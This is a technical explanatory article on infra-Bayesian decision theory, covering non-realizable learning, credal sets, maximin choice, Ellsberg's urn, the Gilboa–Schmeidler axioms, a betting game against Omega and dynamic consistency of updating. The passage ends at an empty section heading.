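# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: choosing well when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses

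## Background: what a Bayesian agent assumes, and how it fails when the truth is missing

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical framework for agents that must learn and act when none of their hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) have developed it since 2020 to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what may happen. Kosoy and Appel replace it with a convex set of distributions and rate a course of action by its worst expected value over the set. They took these sets from imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists already used, and applied them to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards.

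Infra-Bayesian decision theory responds to a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. Bayesian agents have strong guarantees, but nearly all of these guarantees assume that the agent's hypotheses included the true description of the world from the start.

### Agents, environments and regret

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a bird with three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, a hidden mechanism either drops seeds or does nothing, with a fixed probability for each lever. The actions and observations so far make up the history. An environment is a rule that sets the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after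 every possible history. An environment is called a bandit if the probabilities depend only on the latest action, as they do with the levers.

Each turn also brings a reward between 0 and 1. The total over infinitely many turns could be infinite, so theorists discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t turns away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average between 0 and 1. The agent cares mainly about its next 1/(1 − γ) turns or so, and this horizon grows as γ approaches 1.

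A bird ignorant of the mechanism will gather fewer seeds than a bird that knows it, and regret measures the shortfall. Write V(π, μ) for the expected average reward of policy π in environment μ, and let σ be the policy that does best in μ. Then

Reg(π, μ) = V(σ, μ) − V(π, μ).

The agent does not know μ. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it can consider, and a prior, which assigns each of them a probability. A class is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that regret tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. Bandits are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes the usual method, in which the agent plays the action with the highest average reward so far but keeps testing the others, less and less often. Environments with finitely many hidden states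 are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

That proviso excludes traps, which are actions with bad consequences that nothing can undo. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first turn gives reward 1 forever and going right gives reward 0 forever, while in a second environment the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however long the horizon, so no policy learns both environments. The real world is full of traps, above all death, and Matolcsi concedes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of them. Both theories avoid the problem by studying learnable classes.

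### What a grain of truth guarantees

A setting is realizable when some member of the hypothesis class describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable otherwise. A prior over a countable class contains a grain of truth when it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Kalai and Lehrer introduced the phrase in game theory in 1993, for players in a repeated game who each assign some probability to the strategies the others actually follow (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*).

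Even a small prior weight on the truth is enough to limit the agent's forecasting errors. If the prior gives the truth a weight w, the agent's overall forecast, which is the weighted average of all its hypotheses, gives any history at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, the agent's total score can trail that of someone who knew the truth by at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9, however long the sequence runs. Because the total is bounded, the agent can't keep making errors of a constant size forever.

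The classical theorem, by Blackwell and Dubins, is stronger and is called merging of opinions. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, points out that it concerns forecasts over an infinite horizon, so the agent's probabilities for the whole future approach the true ones. Gelb (2025), in a footnote to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes a limit for agents that act. Their forecasts become right about what happens under the policy they follow, but can stay wrong indefinitely about what would have happened under another policy. For example, a bird that has given up on the second lever may misjudge it for life.

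Showing that the agent earns a good reward therefore takes a separate argument. Suppose the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every member positive probability. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the smallest average regret over the class, weighted by the prior. Because the class is learnable, some policy brings the regret on every member to zero in the long-horizon limit, so the smallest average goes to zero as well. The regret on a member with prior weight w is at most 1/w times the average, so the Bayes-optimal policy learns every environment in the class. The argument gives no guarantee for environments outside the class.

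### Why the truth is usually missing

Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses basically because of limits on computation. An agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so they must require less computation than the agent itself. The world requires at least as much, because it contains the agent, and it may also contain other agents that are more complex. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy criticized this as overconfidence: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." They give this belief probability one, since every hypothesis they hold conforms to it, so no evidence can dislodge it.

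Self-reference makes the problem worse, because an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. If it did, it could look up the model's prediction of its next action and do the opposite. Two agents also cannot both have perfect models of each other, because each agent's model of the other would include a perfect model of itself.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid the paradox by constructing a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about the class. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult the device, and answers at random where any definite answer would produce a contradiction. An ordinary computer can approximate the resulting strategies, but it can never compute how close its approximation is. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy criticised earlier work of this kind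 as fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on the same oracle and on the type of prior.

A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner must be able to simulate the truth exactly in order to learn it, and gave an example. A learner must find out which of two functions is assigning numbers to graphs. One function gives the size of the largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another), and the other gives the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no connections among them). Both are infeasible to compute on large graphs. Yet a learner that can choose its graphs needs only one query. It submits a graph of n points, all connected to one another, and the answer is n for cliques and 1 for independent sets. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must come from the complexity of the class of functions as a whole, not that of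 its members.

Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. We want learning algorithms because we do not know most of what the agent will need to know, and writing in even the part we do know would take too much work. The hypothesis class therefore has to be very broad and mostly uninformative. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that such a class could be specified in practice, be feasible to learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but the example lends it some support. The learner ends up knowing the right function but still cannot compute its value for the next large graph, and an agent that chooses by forecasting consequences needs those values.

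Adding hypotheses as one thinks of them does not obviously help either. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal for doing so loses the guarantee of merging with the truth, although a modified scheme keeps a version of that guarantee. For the unmodified Bayesian in a non-realizable setting, the best result that Appel and Kosoy found in the literature was Shalizi's. It covers only passive forecasting and assumes that the true process is ergodic, which means, roughly, that it settles into a stable long-run distribution. Kosoy objects that the physical world settles down only at its heat death, and everything of interest happens before then.

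### Failures outside the class

A Bayesian agent does not always fail when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession is the Bayesian forecast for someone who believes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. If the sequence strictly alternates heads and tails, the forecast tends to 1/2. This misses the pattern, but no other fixed bias describes the sequence better. Gelb contrasts this with a sequence whose runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

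| Flips seen | Heads among them | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 | 32 tails |

At the end of every run, the rule favours the side that is about to stop coming up, and its forecast keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. The forecast also takes longer to correct each time. It favours the wrong side for the first 3 flips of the run of eight, the first 5 of the run of sixteen and the first 11 of the run of thirty-two. No single bias approximates this sequence well, so the forecasts do not converge.

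An agent's actions can fail more completely than its forecasts. In an example of Matolcsi's, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0 on every turn, whatever the agent observes. The observations are 0s and 1s, and the hypothesis class consists of bandits. Consider a policy that plays the bad action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern first breaks. While the policy plays the bad action, a bandit is in effect a coin that shows 1 with some fixed probability p, and the expected number of bad plays is (2 − p)/(1 − p + p²). This is exactly 2 for a fair coin and at most about 2.15, when p is near 0.27. Averaged over a long run, this loss becomes negligible, so the policy's regret tends to zero on every bandit and it has, by definition, learned the class. But in an environment where the observations always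 alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

Adding noise to the sequence does not help the agent, because a laxer version of the policy can fail even when the pattern occasionally breaks, yet still perform almost optimally against any coin. Broadening the class to finite-state environments fixes the failure on 0101, because a two-state machine produces that sequence and a policy that learns the class must handle it. But the same policy may still fail badly on a sequence that has a 1 at each position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else, since every finite-state hypothesis makes that sequence vanishingly unlikely. This sequence follows an exact rule, and a real environment might well produce it.

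Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, and perhaps no training process would produce a policy with such a quirk. But one such policy is enough to show that low regret inside a class doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour outside it.

Bayes-optimal policies do better here. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions do not influence the observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Then it never takes an action that gives less reward than another under every observation, because switching to the better action would raise its expected reward. This guarantee no longer holds once the agent suspects that its actions influence the observations.

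Matolcsi's next example relies on this suspicion. The good action still gives more reward than the bad one, but certain observations now bring a bonus. The observations do not actually depend on the agent's actions. The agent experiments, finds no connection, and is about to settle on the good action when the observations begin to repeat a message in Morse code. The message is that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that playing the bad action until a certain turn will bring a long run of bonuses. The agent complies, but the promised bonuses do not come. A new message then arrives with an apology and an offer for a later turn.

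Whether the agent falls for it again depends on the prior. Suppose that for every turn N the prior gives a fairly large weight to a hypothesis that the offer for turn N is genuine, while all the other hypotheses make any Morse code very improbable. After a few repetitions of the message, the hypothesis that the offer is genuine has most of the posterior probability. The earlier lies don't count against this hypothesis because it concerns only turn N.

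The following numbers illustrate how much the agent can lose this way. Suppose a bonus is worth as much as the advantage of the good action. A message that arrives at turn t asks for the bad action until turn 2t and promises bonuses for the next 9t turns, and the agent gives each message an even chance of being true. Complying then has the higher expected value as long as t is below about 0.4/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, the agent has a horizon of around 1,000 turns and accepts offers until about turn 400. If the messages start early, it forgoes at least about a third of the good action's discounted advantage. A more patient agent does no better, because the period in which it accepts offers grows in proportion to its horizon.

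None of the hypotheses involved is a trap. Each offer concerns a finite stretch of turns, which weighs less and less as the horizon grows, and so the class is learnable. The agent does badly because the environment it actually faces, the one in which every offer is false, is not in the class. (An equally contrived prior can mislead an infra-Bayesian agent as well.)

### What Solomonoff induction learns anyway

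Matolcsi designed that prior to make the agent gullible. A fairer test would use a natural prior, and the standard candidate comes from Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of sequence prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It mixes all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff induction (2026)* suggests calling a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the correct ones whenever the data come from a computable probability measure. Solomonoff's method meets this standard, but the guarantee still assumes a broad form of realizability, because the source of the data must be computable.

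Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked what happens when only part of the data obeys a computable rule. In their running example, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and need not come from any computable source. For six years, experts had been unable to settle whether Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits. They proved that it does. More generally, they proved that when a computable rule fixes some of the bits, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions the rule covers.

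The proof takes all the programs that print the true history and then break the rule, and cuts each one off at the break. The shortened programs form a self-delimiting code, in which no program is the beginning of another. In such a code, flipping the last bit of a string changes its weight by at most a constant factor, so the wrong continuation weighs about as much as the right one. But as the true sequence grows, self-delimiting programs make up a vanishing share of the total weight of programs that print it, so the wrong continuation's share of the forecast approaches zero.

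The result holds for the normalised form of the method. Some programs eventually stop printing, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues showed that without this step, there are sequences of repeated bits on which the probability of the correct even bit keeps falling at least a fixed amount below 1.

The 2011 proof relies on an unpublished result about the vanishing share of self-delimiting programs, which the paper cites as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of it. They reached the same conclusion using a game in which two players distribute probability over a tree of strings, and obtained the first rates of convergence. The sum of the squared errors at the covered positions is finite, so the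 errors converge to zero. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, whereas it is at most k ln 2 plus a constant when a program of k bits computes the entire sequence. Learning part of a pattern in an otherwise lawless sequence is therefore possible, but with a weaker guarantee. The bound on the squared errors is exponential in the length of the rule's program, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for rules in general.

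Lattimore and colleagues left open a noisy version, in which the rule determines only the probability of a bit. For example, each even bit might be 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the other even bits and of the arbitrary odd bits. Matolcsi conjectured in 2023 that Solomonoff induction learns this kind of rule too, but for ordinary Solomonoff induction the question is still open as of November 2026. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved the corresponding statement for a variant whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle.

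The variant succeeds because its class is rich enough to contain its own forecasts. Kusum takes the predictor's forecasts, replaces them with the rule's probabilities wherever the rule applies, and treats the result as a hypothesis. Given the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the class and has positive weight, so the predictor can do worse than it by only a bounded total amount, as in the arithmetic for a grain of truth. The two differ only where the rule applies, so the predictor's forecasts there must approach the rule's probabilities. This argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are too hard to compute to be used in its own hypotheses.

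All these theorems are about prediction, where forecasts don't affect what happens next. Matolcsi is unsure whether a reward-maximising agent with a Solomonoff prior would see through the Morse code, since passive forecasting has nothing like the lure of large future rewards, and hypotheses with traps would first have to be removed from the prior. Matolcsi also thinks it a poor sign that it takes so much work to show that an ideal learner notices a fixed pattern in every second bit. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had taken a more direct approach by letting a hypothesis specify only the rule. For any countable list of such partial hypotheses, Kosoy constructed a forecaster that converges to each one the true source satisfies, whether or not that source is computable.

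## Stating partial knowledge as a set and choosing by the worst case

A rule such as "every even bit is 0" leaves the odd bits unspecified. A single probability distribution can't do the same, because it gives every event a probability, including events that concern only the odd bits. An agent can instead represent the rule as the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences that give probability 1 to the even bits all being 0. Some distributions in this set treat the odd bits as fair coin flips, some make them all 1, and some make them follow a sequence that no computer could generate.

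An agent can state partial knowledge of a probability as a set in the same way. A distribution over whether an event happens takes only one number to specify, the event's probability p. If the agent knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the set contains every value of p in that interval, and the agent has no opinion about which of them is more likely. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

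The agent could instead average over the set, for instance by treating every p in the interval as equally likely. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Kosoy, who replied that the average is again a single distribution. An agent using it would make definite forecasts about the odd bits, and because it has to compute those forecasts, it would again be assuming that the whole world is simple enough to compute.

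Decision theorists call a set of distributions a credal set if it is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so 0.3 and 0.7 belong to the interval and a worst member always exists. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. If the agent thinks that p could be 0.2 or 0.8 and has no view on which, it can't exclude a process that picks one of the two by a coin flip, and for that process p is 0.5. As Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adding these averages to a set never changes the decision of an agent that looks only at worst cases. The expected reward under an average of two distributions is the average of the two expected rewards, so it can't fall below the smaller one.

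A verbal statement can fit several credal sets. Suppose someone flips a coin twice, the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a bet pays 1 if the two flips differ. If the coin has one fixed bias p, the flips differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.42. If the bias can change after the first flip, in response to the result, the probability can be as low as 0.3. Whoever writes the hypothesis therefore has to specify whether the bias is fixed or can change in this way.

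### Lower expectation, maximin and laws

Let C be a credal set and f a quantity such as the reward. The lower expectation of f is its smallest expected value over the set:

E̲_C[f] = min over P in C of E_P[f].

The maximin rule picks the option whose lower expectation is highest. If C has only one member, the lower expectation is the ordinary expected value and the rule is the Bayesian one.

The agent's behaviour affects what happens, so a hypothesis for an agent has to supply a credal set for each policy. A hypothesis of this kind is a law. If the agent follows policy π, the law Λ allows a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories, and the value of the policy is

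V(π, Λ) = min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[R],

where R is the discounted average reward. Appel and Kosoy give the name Murphy to whatever force picks the worst distribution. The mathematics is the same as for a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but in a game the opponent is real. Murphy, as Kosoy explains, only represents the agent's aversion to the uncertainty it cannot quantify. If nothing in the world is hostile, the agent still earns at least V(π, Λ), and usually more.

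*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh each turn. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin agent always pulls the second lever. It does so even if the first lever has been paying better, because under this law past payments carry no information about the next one. The most it can lose compared with the better lever is 0.3 a turn, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulled the first lever could lose 0.5 a turn, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

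A Bayesian has to add a prior to the intervals before choosing a lever. Aryal and colleagues compared the maximin agent with Bayesians who were certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some of these Bayesians pull the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would favour the second lever, as the maximin agent does. The example therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the stated knowledge doesn't supply, but it doesn't show that Bayesians choose badly here.

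Appel and Kosoy first defined a hypothesis as a set of environments, but found that different sets can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons, once, and sees a red or a green light. One set contains two environments, one that always shows red and one that always shows green. Adding a third, in which the left button gives red and the right button gives green, makes no difference, because either button could already produce either colour. Both sets define the same law, which contains everything that matters to the agent's choice.

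### Ellsberg's urn and the axioms for maximin

Worst-case choice over a set of distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Economists became interested in it largely because of thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the best known, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each bet in the table pays $100 if the bet names the ball's colour. Let q be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

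| Winning colours | Probability of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | q | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. The maximin rule produces both preferences. Maximising expected winnings cannot produce both for any single value of q, because the first requires q to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

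The credal set can be narrower than the one in the table. In another version of Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People tend to value a bet on either colour less when the ball comes from the second urn. Kosoy represents this with an interval around 1/2. If the chance of red from the second urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $40, against $50 for the first urn. The interval from 0 to 1 would make both bets on the second urn worthless, so anyone who would pay a dollar for one of them holds a narrower set than the known facts about the urn justify.

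The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley built general theories on such sets. According to Aryal and colleagues, Levi's work, including a 1980 book, helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent belief, and Walley's 1991 book became a standard foundation of imprecise probability. Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a bet as the highest price the agent would pay for it. These prices don't add up as ordinary expected values do. The agent above would pay at most $40 for a bet on red and $40 for a bet on black, but up to $100 for both, because together they are certain to return $100.

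Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, asked which principles of preference lead to this kind of choice. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1989.) They considered preferences between acts, where an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world. Four of their six axioms are standard:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
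- Preferences are continuous, so a small enough admixture of a third act doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The other two axioms concern hedging. Under the independence axiom of classical expected utility theory, a preference between two acts still holds when we mix both with the same third act. This can fail for Ellsberg's second urn. An agent that flips a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. This mixture is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $40, whereas the classical axiom would make all three equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. They call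 this certainty-independence. Their last axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either.

They proved that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique, and the utility scale is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. In the proof, the axioms imply that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. By a standard theorem on separating convex sets, there is then a distribution for each act under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. Together these distributions make up the credal set.

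The theorem gives the maximin rule the same type of foundation that expected utility has. How well it supports the rule depends on whether good choice requires uncertainty aversion, which critics of maximin dispute. The theorem also derives the set from the agent's preferences, so it doesn't show which set the agent's evidence supports. Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest reading the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The axioms then lead to the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald had proposed for statisticians who have no prior.

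### From forecasting to acting

None of this work covers how an agent could learn which credal set is true of its surroundings. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster addresses that problem for passive forecasting. It has a list of partial hypotheses, which Kosoy calls incomplete models, and converges to every one that the true source satisfies. Each model is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. Converging to a model M means that, with probability 1, the distance between the forecast and M conditioned on the observations so far tends to zero.

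The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Whenever a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet at its prices is favourable under every distribution in the set. For each model, Kosoy adds gamblers who look for such bets. A fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and this limits what any one of them can win. If the forecast stayed away from a true model forever, that model's gamblers would win without limit, so the forecast must approach the model.

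Kosoy calls the setting partially realizable. The source must satisfy some model on the list, but an adversary may choose any source that model allows, even in response to the forecasts. The models can also describe noisy rules. If the list includes the rule that makes each even bit 1 with probability 2/3, Kosoy's forecaster learns it. Nobody has proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction does the same. The convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Roughly, the forecasts become reliable for a fixed period ahead, not for the whole infinite future at once. Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover how much computation the forecaster needs.

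The 2017 forecaster does not act, and it still outputs a single distribution. It must assign probabilities to the lawless bits, and an agent that maximised expected reward using them would be acting on guesses. The framework that Appel and Kosoy presented in 2020 keeps the sets and uses them to choose the agent's policy by maximin. They replaced sets of sequences with laws, so that outcomes can depend on the policy. They also handled environments that predict the agent and gave a method of updating that agrees with the agent's original plan. This method needs objects more general than credal sets.

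### A bet against Omega

A betting game shows how a set can help an agent facing someone cleverer than itself. There are two yes-no questions, A and B. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega, a predictor, knows the true answers and how the agent would bet on either question. It asks the agent one of them. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse, and a bet wins 1.1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.

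Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the answers. He expects to be right half the time whichever question he hears, so he values a bet at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05 and accepts. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks a question he would get wrong, so his average result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the questions but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses between them. Her credal set contains one distribution for every rule Omega might use, including rules that depend on the true answers. The table gives the worst case for each way she might play.

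| Policy | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| Bet a fixed answer on each question | −0.475 |
| Bet on A but refuse if asked B | −0.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 |
| Bet by a fair coin that Omega can't foresee | +0.05 |

Without such a coin, Ingrid refuses and gets 0. If Omega in fact picks its questions at random, she gets 0.05 less per game than she would by accepting.

The last row of the table matters because Ingrid's refusal depends on her having no private source of randomness. If she had one, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asks, and she should bet. Kosoy notes that under maximin a random choice can be strictly better than every fixed one, which never happens to a Bayesian. Appel and Kosoy still work with deterministic policies, because a random policy presupposes random bits that the rest of the world can't see or influence. In their version, an agent with a coin or a random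 number generator treats the device as part of the environment, and the law specifies how far to trust it, since a generator might be insecure, or biased in a strong magnetic field. If the law lets Omega foresee the flips, the coin doesn't help and Ingrid refuses again.

Bob's loss may not be the fault of Bayesianism, since he could avoid it by dropping his independence assumption. Suppose he gives probability s to the hypothesis that Omega asks whichever question he would get wrong, and otherwise expects a random question. A bet is then worth 0.05 − 0.525s to him, so he refuses to bet once s exceeds about 0.095.

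He refuses, however, only if he thinks that the choice of question depends on the bets he is going to make. Believing that the choice is correlated with the answers isn't enough. Given any fixed joint distribution of questions and answers, one answer to the question he hears is at least as likely as the other, so he can bet on that answer and expect at least +0.05. Standard reinforcement learning excludes hypotheses in which the question depends on future bets, because its environments respond only to actions the agent has already taken. Ingrid doesn't need to formulate such a hypothesis. Murphy picks the selection rule after her policy is fixed, so the minimum already allows for an Omega that knows her bets.

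Bob loses because his hypotheses exclude the Omega he meets, so the example doesn't show that Bayesians are exploitable in general. Ingrid would lose in the same way if her credal set contained only selection rules that ignore the answers. Her advantage is that she can get a safe hypothesis by assuming less, while Bob has to think of the specific threat and give it a probability.

### Combining hypotheses with or without weights

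Bob and Ingrid start from the same possible selection rules. Bob gives each rule a weight and averages them, while Ingrid puts them all into one set. Infra-Bayesian theory allows both operations on credal sets as well as on single distributions.

Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the credal sets of several hypotheses. A weighted mixture, which Aryal and colleagues call classical, has a prior weight w_i for each hypothesis. To form it, take one distribution from each set, average them with these weights, and collect the results of every possible selection. The lower expectation of the mixture is the weighted average of the separate lower expectations:

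E̲[f] = w₁ E̲_C₁[f] + w₂ E̲_C₂[f] + …

An unweighted or Knightian mixture is the union of the sets, with the gaps filled in to make it convex. Its lower expectation is the smallest of the separate ones:

E̲[f] = min(E̲_C₁[f], E̲_C₂[f], …).

Whether the agent weights its hypotheses or takes their union can change what it does. Suppose a lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 according to one hypothesis, and between 0.6 and 0.8 according to another. The agent can instead take a sure payment of 0.4. With equal weights, the lever's lower expectation is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45, so the agent pulls it. Under the union, the lower expectation is 0.3, so the agent takes the sure payment. It also takes the sure payment if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, because the lever's lower expectation is then 0.33.

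In Kosoy's usual construction, as described on AXRP, the agent has an ordinary Bayesian prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a credal set. If the agent instead took the union of these sets, a single hypothesis that allows anything to happen would make the others useless. Its set contains all the others, so the union would also allow anything, and the agent would lose the information in the other hypotheses. In a weighted mixture, giving that hypothesis weight 0.01 lowers the value of a policy by at most 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

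Weights need a justification, though, and the agent uses sets because it often has no basis for assigning probabilities. A poor weight does the least harm where experience can correct it, and the most where a mistake causes a very large or permanent loss. Aryal and colleagues apply this distinction in one of their experiments. Their agent has two levers and puts ordinary weights on which one pays more often, since it can learn this by trying them. It uses the union for whether the world is safe or risky, where in a risky world the better-paying lever occasionally loses 1,000. This division is the modeller's choice. If the modeller also put a weight on the risky world, the agent's caution would depend on the size of that weight.

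## Updating on evidence without abandoning the original plan

So far the agent has chosen a complete policy before anything happens. An agent with unlimited computing power could choose once and follow that policy forever. A realistic agent observes something, revises its beliefs and then decides what to do next. Dynamic consistency requires these two procedures to agree. Appel and Kosoy state it for two policies that differ only in what they do after some history. If one of them looks better once the agent has seen that history and updated, it must also have been better from the start.

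Bayesian agents satisfy this automatically. If L is the event that the agent observes, its expected reward before the observation is

P(L) E[R | L] + P(not L) E[R | not L].

The agent's action after seeing L affects only E[R | L], so the action that maximises this term also maximises the sum. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayes' rule. It also proves a converse, that an expected-utility maximiser who adopts a new probability distribution after each observation and stays dynamically consistent must adopt the one Bayes' rule gives.

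The argument fails for a maximin agent because the distribution that is worst for the whole sum need not be worst for either part. A distribution may give terrible results after L but such good results otherwise that it never determines the minimum. An agent that conditions each distribution in its credal set separately and then looks for the worst case no longer counts those good results. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this was why the framework needed objects more general than credal sets.

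### A coin and two environments

In Appel and Kosoy's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

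| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The maximin policy is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin shows heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so conditioning each one separately leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Either answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although by the standard of its original plan, saying "heads" halves the guaranteed expected reward.

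This tie becomes a reversal if REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads. Matching the coin then guarantees 0.3, and always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, so the agent plans to always say "tails". But after the coin lands heads, separate conditioning gives "heads" a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads".

In the original example, an agent that can randomise does better than any policy in the table. If it says "tails" on tails, and on heads says "heads" with probability 1/4, its expected reward is 0.625 in both environments. Separate conditioning would still mislead it into saying "heads" with probability 1/2 after heads. That would equalise its expected reward in the two environments from that point on, but lower the whole policy's guarantee to 0.5. Appel and Kosoy leave out random policies, partly for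 the reason given with the game against Omega and partly because they describe predictors using an infinite reward, a method that doesn't work with random policies.

### Scales and offsets

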